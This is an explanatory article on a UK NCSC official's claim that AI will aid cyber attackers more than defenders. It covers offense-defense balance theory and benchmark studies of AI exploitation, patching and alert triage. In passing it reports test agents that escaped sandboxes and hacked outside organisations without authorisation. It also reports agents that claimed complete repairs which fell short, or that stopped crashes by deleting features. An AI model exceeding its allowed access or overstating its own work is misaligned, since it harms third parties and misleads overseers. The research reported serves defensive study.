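# The UK official's warning that AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders

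## What Dave Chismon wrote

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published the blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* on the centre's website on 21 September 2026. He argues that defenders of computer systems cannot use artificial intelligence (AI) as freely as attackers can. He says the threat from AI-enabled attacks is therefore likely to grow, and that automated defence might not keep up. Much of the post is advice on where defenders can safely begin using AI.

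The NCSC is the British government's technical authority on computer security. It is part of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the UK's signals intelligence agency. It dates from 2016, when, by its own account, the government merged teams from GCHQ, the domestic security service MI5 and other parts of the state. Its staff help organisations limit the damage from serious attacks and write guidance for companies, public bodies and private citizens, but its blog posts have no legal force.

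A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes one. Once a vulnerability becomes public, attackers try to exploit it before the owners of the affected systems patch them. Many larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks and starts the response.

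Agentic AI is AI that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools. An earlier NCSC post, which New Business reprinted, similarly defines it as tools that can plan, make decisions and act on a user's behalf. A chatbot can explain a firewall rule, while an agent with the right permissions can write the rule and switch it on. Agentic defence means using such agents to protect systems by finding weaknesses, detecting intruders or making changes.

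### The argument in five steps

Chismon begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Two trade outlets quoted at length the reasoning that follows. The security news site The Record did so in a story by Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, and ITPro did so in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The reasoning has five steps.

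1. An attack has a clear success signal, and defence often has none. The attacker's questions are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a particular vulnerability. If the exploit works, or if malware on the victim's machine "calls home" to the attacker, the result is unambiguous, and automated tools do well with results of that kind. Defensive work, Chismon wrote, "doesn't always have a clear success state". A quiet week after a new firewall rule could mean that the rule stopped an attack, or that nobody attacked.

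2. A failed attack merely fails, while a failed defensive action can break a live system, one that the organisation is relying on at that moment. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN (the encrypted link through which staff reach the company network from outside) and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. In either case the defender has caused the very disruption that the defence was there to prevent.

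3. So a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Both earlier steps feed into this one: the possible harm is large, and success is hard to measure. Some board members, Chismon wrote, would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defensive action with the same result, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

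4. So defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Chismon called this "an inconvenient truth". The claim is about the manner of use. An attacker can let an agent try something a hundred times and keep the one attempt that succeeds, but a defender whose agent makes ninety-nine mistakes on a live system may have ninety-nine outages to explain.

5. So the threat from AI-enabled attacks will grow, and agentic defence "might struggle to keep up unless we approach things differently".

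The first two steps describe attack and defence as kinds of work, and they would apply to any automation, including the simple scripts administrators have used for decades. The third is a claim about whom organisations hold responsible. Only the fifth is a forecast, and it covers both the danger from attackers and the pace of defence. As ITPro quotes him, Chismon expects the threat from attacks to grow, which could happen without more attacks if each one became faster or harder to stop.

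The fourth step leaves room for much automation, because defenders already use attackers' methods in places where a mistake would do little harm. These methods include penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems and report how they did it, and vulnerability research, the search for unknown flaws. Both can be highly technical, and according to ITPro both generally happen in ways that keep the risk to the business low. Testers work on an application before it goes live and report the flaws they find to the development team, which fixes them.

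The other case is a SOC. Chismon noted that setting one up is usually slow and often expensive, because the organisation has to agree legal terms and policies and then export data from its live systems to a separate platform. Analysts can then use that platform to look for malicious activity and separate serious alerts from trivial ones before anyone acts. In both cases, the organisation does a lot of preparatory work so that its later work can be technical and quick.

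That partly explains the condition in the fifth step. Chismon uses "approach things differently" to mean that defenders should stop copying attackers. He writes that defenders who mimic attackers' agentic tools risk breaking things, and that they should start from the constraints they work under instead. He first recommends low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence (reports on what attackers are doing) for a human analyst. In these tasks, the AI usually advises a person and does not touch a system directly. For more ambitious uses, the post includes a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is.

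Chismon also conceded that nobody yet knows how to prove that an apparently low-risk action really is low-risk. One of the research questions in the post is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to it. If so, a defender could close the unused routes automatically and be sure that no client would be cut off. This would open the way to automated hardening, which means changing systems in advance so that they offer attackers fewer openings. Chismon expects hardening to be crucial against AI-enabled attacks. But the work "will take time, effort, and research", and until it is done organisations should go on improving their security "the traditional way".

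### The post and the headline

The Record ran Martin's story on 22 September under the headline "AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders, says UK official". Many people will know Chismon's post only from this coverage, which differs from it in several ways.

Chismon wrote that agentic defence "might" struggle, but the headline's "is set to" expresses no doubt. The headline also omits his condition, which made the outcome depend on what defenders do next, and gives no hint of the second half of the post's subtitle, "there's much they can do to unlock the potential of agentic cyber defence". It adds the words "much more", which compare the total benefit that AI brings to each side, whereas the five steps compare how freely each side can use one kind of AI. Defenders might use agents less freely and still gain a great deal from AI, for instance by finding flaws in software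 before its release.

The article is more careful than its headline. Martin's opening sentence says defenders cannot "yet" use AI as freely as attackers, and he later mentions the low-risk uses, the framework and the remark that defenders can do much. But near the top, he moves Chismon's hedge by reporting him as saying that AI-enabled attacks would "likely" grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. In the wording ITPro quotes, Chismon hedges about whether defence will struggle, and he describes growth in the threat rather than in attacks.

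The headline has some basis. The fourth step is a claim that attackers hold an advantage, and the NCSC had used similar language before. In an earlier post about Cyber Shield, the government's programme for national-scale agentic defence, the agency warned of a growing "risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker", as The Record reported. Martin's headline turns that risk into an expectation. Global Security Mag, in *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders*, then put nearly the same words in quotation marks, followed by "UK official warns", as if they were Chismon's own. ITPro's headline about the same post had the opposite emphasis, with the NCSC "talks up" agents for cyber defence first and the inconvenient truth second.

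The difference between the headline and the post affects what would count as evidence against Chismon. A year in which defenders did well with AI would contradict the headline, but not the post if they did well by following its advice to use agents for low-risk tasks and keep people in charge of the rest. His forecast is hard to prove wrong because the word "might" and the "unless" clause each allow for a different outcome. The earlier steps in his argument are firmer and can be tested more directly against evidence.

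### The summer before the post

On 22 June 2026, three months before Chismon wrote, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a more prominent warning in a joint statement to boards and executives. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, was among the signatories. The agencies expected frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. They wrote that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

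The agencies advised leaders to expose fewer systems to the outside, patch faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten control over who can access what, and rehearse for incidents. They acknowledged that none of this was new. A week or so later, the security writer Bruce Schneier also called the advice pretty much standard in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, and found the statement "more measured than some of the breathless headlines about it". Chismon's post, then, was the second NCSC warning of the year to reach many readers in a stronger form than the original.

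On the use of AI in defence, the June statement conflicts with Chismon less than it first seems to. The agencies wrote that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." In September Chismon, a senior member of Horne's staff, wrote that defenders cannot do the same, or at least not in the same way. But the agencies had four uses in mind: detecting vulnerabilities earlier, improving software quality, monitoring unusual behaviour and responding faster to incidents. The first three need not change a live system. The statement's opening lines also partly match Chismon's forecast, because they describe AI as improving defence "over time" but already accelerating the threat. Patching is harder to reconcile, since the agencies want it faster and one of Chismon's two examples of defence gone wrong is a patch that takes down the VPN.

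Between the statement and the post, AI models under test reached real systems in a series of incidents. Martin says these involved models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and that most got in by basic means. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In another case, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. TechRadar says Meta and Google have each disclosed one escape from a test environment, and Anthropic has disclosed more than one incident. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants, pointed out that the agents in that test had unrestricted access to the open internet.

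In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the Hugging Face incident a watershed for cyber security because it gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker will be able to do in the coming months. That is a reasonable inference about capability, but the incidents are weaker evidence about the amount of crime, because the agents belonged to AI developers and testers who had not meant them to attack outsiders. Martin adds that attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the summer's record rate of patching.

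They are also a reason for caution about agents in general, whether attackers or defenders run them. On 20 August, after several such incidents, the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that build or operate agentic AI. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency told these organisations to run agents in sandboxes (closed environments cut off from other systems), have people oversee them and tightly limit what the agents can access. The advice also applies to organisations that use agents for their own defence.

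## What it means for AI to favour attackers

The claim that AI favours attackers is about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard or costly it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or containing the attack. The concept comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998) defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an invader must spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and the defender has the easier task. Writers on cyber security use much the same definition, with computer systems in place of territory.

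The claim that AI favours attackers can mean either that attackers have the advantage over defenders or that AI shifts the balance towards attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) separates these two questions. Scholars lean towards the view that attackers already had the advantage in cyberspace, though there is no consensus. AI could reduce that advantage without ending it, in which case attackers would still be ahead even though AI had helped defenders more.

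### Three ways to measure it

The usual measure is the cost of an attack relative to the cost of defending against it, and this ratio varies enormously with the kind of attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities inside seemingly helpful software fixes. Such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, while some other kinds of attack cost more than the defence.

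Another measure is the share of attacks that succeed. This is hard to calculate because victims may never notice failed attacks, and it can fall even as attackers do better. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), attackers are willing to fail repeatedly because cheap attempts need only a few successes to turn a profit. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts and 5% succeed, which gives 50 break-ins. AI then makes attempts so cheap that the criminals make 10,000, and break-ins rise to 200 even though the success rate falls to 2%.

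Most people care about total harm, but it also depends on how many people want to attack, how much the victims rely on their computers and how quickly they recover. A country with weak defences may suffer no war deaths because nobody wants to invade it. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* likewise objects to treating deaths in conflict as a measure of the balance.

*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities or tracking how they change.

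### Slayton's objection

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar of science and technology, argued that there is no single balance for all of cyberspace, only balances between particular adversaries, each with its own skills and technologies. Her calculation includes value as well as cost, comparing what an operation is worth to the attacker, minus its cost, with what the defence is worth to the defender, minus its cost.

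Slayton accepted that complexity helps attackers in principle. If both sides search for vulnerabilities scattered at random through a huge system, the defender is unlikely to find every one first. But *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, her 2017 policy brief on the article, lists ways organisations can improve those odds. They can check software for common errors before release, scan it continually and keep it updated. They also have complete access to their own systems, while an attacker has only certain ways in. She concluded that cyber defences had until then failed largely because of poor management.

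Her main case was Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, which she attributes to the United States and Israel. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Most of the expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to know how the plant controlled the pressure in the centrifuges, and engineers tend to keep that kind of knowledge in their heads. But both sides valued the programme so highly that the perceived benefits greatly exceeded the costs.

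Slayton found that skilled labour, such as the hackers who find vulnerabilities and the administrators who manage systems, was the main cost on both sides. AI agents can now do some of that labour, so technology may matter more to the balance than it did in 2017, though they are less help with knowledge that nobody has written down. Her central point still applies, because it takes a capable organisation to put cheaper labour to use. Chismon agrees that defence depends on how organisations work, but he draws a gloomier conclusion. Slayton argues that good management lets defenders catch up, while Chismon thinks a well-run organisation also has reasons to hold its AI agents back.

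### Four different claims

People who say that AI favours attackers may mean any of the following:

- AI is more capable at attack than at defence.
- Attackers adopt AI faster than defenders, or use it more freely.
- Attacks become more numerous.
- Harm rises.

Each of these can be true without the others, but they are easy to confuse. *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue from the late summer of 2026, contains all three. It relays a report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI can launch more than twice as many attacks as before, which is a claim about numbers, and it describes a power plant shutdown, which is an example of harm. It then states that AI capabilities currently empower attackers more than defenders, and begins the explanation with the countless vulnerabilities in computer networks. Those vulnerabilities existed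 before AI, so they help explain why attackers already had an advantage, but they do not show that AI is better at attacking than at defending.

Some evidence on capability counts against an attacker's advantage. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The gap was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted only if it kept the service available and prevented every intrusion. The two percentages measure different things, and no business depended on the systems in the contests. Still, the results don't support the idea that AI is naturally better at attack.

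The NCSC does not hold that view either. In April 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that frontier AI could be a net positive for cyber defence if people secured it properly, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. The agency's public position, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) summarises it, is that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries do.

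Chismon's argument is also mainly about adoption. His point about success signals does concern capability, since a tool that can detect whether it has succeeded can correct itself. But ITPro reports him as saying that automating defence is generally less about overcoming technical challenges than about organisational politics. Most of his argument would hold even if AI were equally good at attack and defence, because defenders would still be accountable for anything an agent broke.

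Global Security Mag published comments on the post from Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who pointed out that an attacker also can't give an agent broad access and leave it unsupervised. The agent might scan the wrong target, contact a victim or leave evidence of who is running it, and the attacker could go to prison. An engineer whose agent breaks the VPN is more likely to face an outage review. Krell's objection narrows the gap that Chismon describes, especially for criminals within reach of the police, but it matters less for hackers working for a government that protects them.

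Faster adoption leads to more attacks only if attackers use the resources they save to make more attempts. They might instead make the same number of attacks and prepare each one better. More attacks cause more harm only if enough of them succeed, or if the successful ones do enough damage. Chismon's forecast that the threat will grow therefore needs evidence about how attackers behave, as well as his account of what holds defenders back.

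### How adoption alone can shift the balance

An invented example shows how much difference adoption can make. Suppose that an attack costs £10,000 and preventing it also costs £10,000. AI then cuts both costs to £2,000. If everyone used it, the two sides would still be level. But suppose that every attacker uses it and only 30% of defenders do. The average defender then pays:

0.3 × £2,000 + 0.7 × £10,000 = £7,600

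That is 3.8 times the attacker's cost, although the technology helps both sides equally. If 60% of defenders used AI, the average would be £5,200, or 2.6 times the attacker's cost. At 90% it would be £2,800, or 1.4 times.

The average defender now pays £7,600 instead of £10,000, even though the balance has moved sharply towards attackers. So reports that AI is saving security teams money do not count against the adoption claim. No defender in the example actually pays the average. Those with AI pay £2,000, the same as the attacker, while those without it still pay £10,000. Real organisations in the second group include what researchers call trailing-edge organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes these as under-resourced bodies that run old systems and face attackers strengthened by AI, but cannot adopt AI defences. Attackers who can choose between targets have good reason to choose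 these organisations.

Chismon is more concerned with how freely defenders use AI than with how many use it, but the same calculation applies. If every defender uses AI, but only for the tasks that made up 30% of the original cost because the rest involve changes to live systems, each defender pays £7,600.

### When both sides invest more

The example treats the effect of AI as a single step. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides keep investing more, the growth can favour attack at first and defence later.

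They illustrate the idea with a defender building a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border gives little protection, because the attacker goes round it. Doubling the length closes the gap, so the second half of the money buys far more protection than the first. Attackers exploit the gaps when investment is low, but as it grows the defender runs out of gaps to fill.

For cyber security, the paper models the search for zero days, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker has found and the defender has not.

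1. The defender's system contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities, N. In their illustration N is 10.
2. Attacker and defender both search. One unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average, until there are none left. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D.
3. The two searches are independent. Whatever the attacker finds, the chance that the defender has missed it is therefore the share of all vulnerabilities that the defender has not found.
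4. A vulnerability that both sides find is useless to the attacker, because the defender can patch it.

The number of zero days the attacker can expect to hold is what the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Effort by each side | Attacker finds | Defender misses | Expected zero days |
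|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as extra effort. An AI tool that makes both sides three times as productive could raise their effective effort from 1 to 3, which more than doubles the attacker's zero days, or from 3 to 9, which more than halves them. Whom a better tool favours therefore depends on how thoroughly both sides were searching before.

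The model assumes that no new vulnerabilities appear during the search. In practice developers keep adding them, and defenders reach the favourable end of the table only if they find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones arrive. The assumption that the searches are independent may instead understate defenders' success, because attackers and defenders who use similar AI tools may tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for this reason.

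Chismon's argument raises two further difficulties. First, the defenders he describes do not keep pace with attackers. If the defender puts in only 30% of the attacker's effort, the number of zero days under the formula rises until the attacker has found all ten vulnerabilities, seven of which the defender has missed. The balance still turns in the defender's favour, but only at a much higher level of investment. Second, the model counts a vulnerability as dealt with once the defender finds it, but it still has to be patched, and defenders may hesitate to install a patch on a live system.

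The model also leaves out attacks that don't need an undiscovered flaw, such as phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over access. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing for future work. Martin reported that in some of the summer's incidents, AI models got in by reusing exposed credentials. Finding every flaw in the software would not have stopped those intrusions.

### Ciaran Martin's equilibrium

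Ciaran Martin founded the NCSC and ran it until 2020. (Alexander Martin, who reported on Chismon's post for The Record, is a different person.) In *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government in June 2025, he asked why cyberspace had seen so much harm but none of the predicted catastrophes, and gave three reasons.

The first is that societies do not leave human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the cancellations caused chaos, but the planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. The second is that only a few highly capable actors, mostly states, have the most destructive tools, and they think about the consequences before using them. The third is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers, to equal or greater effect. Both sides scan the internet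 for unpatched systems, for instance, and the outcome depends on who does it better and whether the systems' owners act on the warnings.

Ciaran Martin thought AI put the greatest strain on the second of these, because it lowers the cost and difficulty of attacks and so could give powerful tools to groups that feel no need for restraint. He expected attackers' and defenders' tools to stay roughly equal if governments and security companies kept up, and he thought the role of computers in human safety was a matter of choice. In an interview with Computer Weekly, *Ciaran Martin* (2025), he was optimistic about how defenders' capabilities would compare with attackers' but said it was too early to tell who had the advantage.

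Ciaran Martin was explaining why catastrophe had not happened. By his own figures, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 did more than $10 billion of economic harm within six weeks, and he still counted those years as part of the equilibrium. Attacks could become much more common and more costly without upsetting it, so his optimism does not contradict Chismon's forecast. He also wrote before the models of 2026. By April of that year, Horne was saying that frontier AI was rapidly enabling people to discover and exploit existing vulnerabilities at scale, which makes the spread of powerful tools a more pressing worry than when Martin described it.

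### What the expert reviews conclude

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, calls the balance between attackers and defenders "critical but dynamic". It leaves open which side AI benefits more, since both can use the same tools to find vulnerabilities. It treats the outcome as partly dependent on choices about who gets access to models, what research receives funding and what standards apply to deployment.

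The report's position on adoption is close to the one Chismon published seven months later. Defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, but there are no standard quality-assurance methods for showing that an AI tool is reliable, a constraint attackers don't face. The report's conclusions about the number of attacks and the harm they cause are much less certain. It finds that AI is contributing to faster and larger attacks but that its effect on their frequency is unknown, partly because a recorded increase might only mean that defenders have become better at detecting them.

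Some of its evidence on capability is now out of date because of the summer's incidents. It stated that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous one in the real world. The incidents do not settle whether AI helps attackers more, because defenders can use the same gains in capability.

The National Academies judged that advances in AI were likely to give attackers the advantage in the near term. Attackers can use AI to carry out reconnaissance and search for vulnerabilities in less time and fewer steps. Defenders will find it harder to speed up checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches, because this work involves several teams and a careless change can do damage. The Academies thought AI could shift the balance towards defenders in the longer term, provided investment and coordination continue.

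## Whether attacks give AI a clearer sign of success

Chismon's first premise is that attacks have a clear success signal while defence, as Martin quoted him, "doesn't always have a clear success state". *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes the same difference. It calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a working exploit is proof on its own. Stopping one exploit doesn't prove that a patch is sound, because the patch may leave a variant open or work only by disabling the feature that contained the flaw.

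The word "always" allows for exceptions, and there are important ones on both sides.

### Why the signal matters

Developers use success signals to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to judge the attempts, but the score must be reliable, because a model trained on a faulty score learns to get high scores instead of doing the task.

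A success signal also lets an agent retry until something works. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

An attacker who can see which of 20 attempts worked has an 88% chance of success. A defender who has 20 candidate fixes but can't tell which are good has to pick one, and still has a 10% chance of picking a good one.

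Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured something close to this in defence. They planted vulnerabilities in real open-source software and gave agents 250 tasks that involved finding and fixing them, with no hint of what the flaws were or where. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of single attempts and at least once in four attempts on 79% of the tasks. A defender would gain those 12 percentage points only with a checker that could identify the successful attempt. Retrying also helped less than the formula suggests, because the agent failed all four attempts on 52 tasks.

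Spending shows a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models hacking puzzles that end with the capture of a hidden string, and questions from a competition in which SOC analysts investigate recorded intrusions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56% of the puzzles within $0.80 each and 74% within $2.10. The larger budget raised its score on the investigations only from 91% to 94%, but it had little room to improve. DeepSeek v4 Flash had more room, but its investigation score stayed at 73% while its puzzle score rose ten points. GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations (seven points) than on the puzzles (three points).

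### Attacks with a poor signal

Breaking in is only the start of many attacks. A spy may need to stay on a network for months without anyone noticing, and can learn very little from the lack of a response. The defenders may have missed the intrusion, or they may be watching it to learn what the intruder wants. Retrying doesn't help either, since one noticed attempt can end the operation. Criminals who lock a victim's files and demand a ransom have less of this problem, because they eventually reveal themselves and payment is a very clear sign of success.

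An AI searching for unknown vulnerabilities also lacks a clear sign of success at first, because code that looks flawed may be harmless. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models), most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. On that combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

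The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the increase may be due to people looking harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had already checked, the model found one minor vulnerability and produced four false reports. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

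This fits Chismon's premise, since the clear jump came in the skill where success is easier to confirm. But the support is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left strong models room to improve, so a jump in that skill could have gone unmeasured. The review also shows that Mythos Preview produced relatively few false reports, partly because it could build an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw was real. Defenders benefit from the same proof when they test their own software before release.

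### How to check a patch

Repair is the defensive task with the best success signal. A program can run the exploit against the patched software to see whether it now fails, then run the software's tests to see whether the rest still works. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write the score as a product:

R = S × F

S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the software still passes its functionality tests and 0 otherwise. A patch that stops the attack by breaking the software therefore scores 0.

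With a check like this, researchers can compare attack and repair on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems. Companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each vulnerability. The study tested agents on three tasks: detecting a flaw without any description of it, exploiting a flaw they had details of, and patching one. With up to three attempts at each task, the best score by any agent was 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for patching. Those models were from early 2025, and the detection score in particular is now out of date.

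Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, ran a similar comparison on newer models. Their largest set contained 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory.

| Study | Agent | Flaws exploited | Flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI Codex with o3 | 47.5% | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
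| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% |
| Heldt and colleagues | OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |
| Heldt and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| Heldt and colleagues | OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |

Neither attack nor defence leads in every result. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at patching inside Claude Code and better at exploiting inside the researchers' own software. Zhang and colleagues suggest the commercial coding tools help with patches because they are built for editing files. In the 2026 results, GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but patched only three more, which resembles the uneven progress Epoch AI found. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at patching than at exploiting, but the difference was too small to be statistically conclusive.

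Heldt and colleagues also tested agents in five private software environments, some with real flaws that nobody had yet patched, so that the agents could not look up or remember a published solution. The agents scored higher on repair in two of the environments and on attack in three. They also scored higher on repair in two further sets of cryptography tasks. Which task agents do better seems to depend on the kind of flaw and the agent, and these experiments give little reason to think that repair is always harder for AI.

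### What the check misses

A patch can pass its check and still be wrong. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They first ran each patched program on the one input known to crash the original, which is the only check in many earlier benchmarks. Then they generated other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and harmless inputs to test whether the patched program gave the same output as a correctly repaired one. They also ran each project's own tests.

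Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97% of tasks. It stopped all the related crashes in 82%, and in 59% it did so without changing the program's proper behaviour. The average across all 11 agents fell from 83% on the simplest test to 45% on the full one. The drop is probably smaller for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose cases where the cause lay some distance from the crash. In the most common type of failure, the agent added a check at the point of the crash without fixing the cause. In one case, an agent stopped the crash by deleting an entire feature.

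The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) publicly tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, where competing systems found and patched vulnerabilities without human help. For the 2025 final, security experts wrote 63 new flaws by hand, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java, so that no system could have memorised the fixes. Shen and colleagues cite a later study of patches by Claude Code and by Team Atlanta, one of the top three teams. Patches from both could pass every automatic check, yet 16% to 38% of them were wrong.

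Shen and colleagues also reran the top three systems on their own benchmark with 2026 models. Team Atlanta's Atlantis solved 48% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 43% and Theori's RoboDuck 30%. All three did worse than the three leading general-purpose coding agents, which solved 57% to 59%, even though Atlantis had a budget of up to $20 per task and the others had $5. Atlantis fell short partly because its designers had built in fixed procedures to compensate for weaker models. The contest was good evidence that researchers can score automated defence, but its rankings are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

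Most defenders also cannot run the full check, because it compares the agent's patch with a correct one, and a defender who already had a correct patch would not need the agent. They can compare the patched program with the unpatched one, but this is less reliable because a good patch sometimes changes behaviour on purpose. Tests written for the software cover only what their authors thought of. A company's payroll program may depend on some odd behaviour in the software that no test covers, and if a patch changes that behaviour, the company may not find out until staff go unpaid. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* similarly criticises the patching benchmarks used in research for containing too few tests of harmless use.

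A defender also cannot rely on an agent's own report that a repair is complete. In a review of sampled runs from the private environments of Heldt and colleagues, the agent reported a complete repair in 12 runs with a known score, and nine of those repairs fell short of full marks. The researchers also looked at 524 points in the defending agents' work where the original exploit had stopped working. At 92 of them, another exploit still succeeded. Some of those points came in the middle of a repair, so 92 in 524 is not the failure rate of finished patches.

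In the same experiments, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. This figure needs even more care, because the attacker could read the patch and also won whenever the patch failed to build or broke the software. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds in detail, so they do not say how many of the 115 patches the attacker bypassed.

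Good checks also take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues report that adding systems and tasks took up to tens of hours each. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of AI judges and then reviewed every task by hand, so that their checks would reject incomplete patches but accept unusual, correct ones. Tests of attack need some of this care too. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave agents 898 real flaws to turn into working exploits. According to Epoch AI, an agent proves success by reaching a secret string, and an AI judge then decides whether it used the intended flaw, which wouldn't matter to a real attacker.

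### Detection and the problem of silence

Chismon's premise is strongest for detection. If a SOC sees no sign of an intruder, there may be no intruder, or the SOC may have looked in the wrong place. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents handle this uncertainty. The study replayed four days of recorded company activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 from a staged attack and the rest from normal activity. For each alert, the agent searched the logs and then either dismissed the alert or passed it to a human analyst.

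The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, and each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Empty searches were a large part of the problem. With one widely used method, agents dismissed 99% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. The habit is understandable because it was right about four times in five. Across all five methods, agents that found nothing and dismissed the alert were right 937 times and wrong 211 times, and every error was a missed attack.

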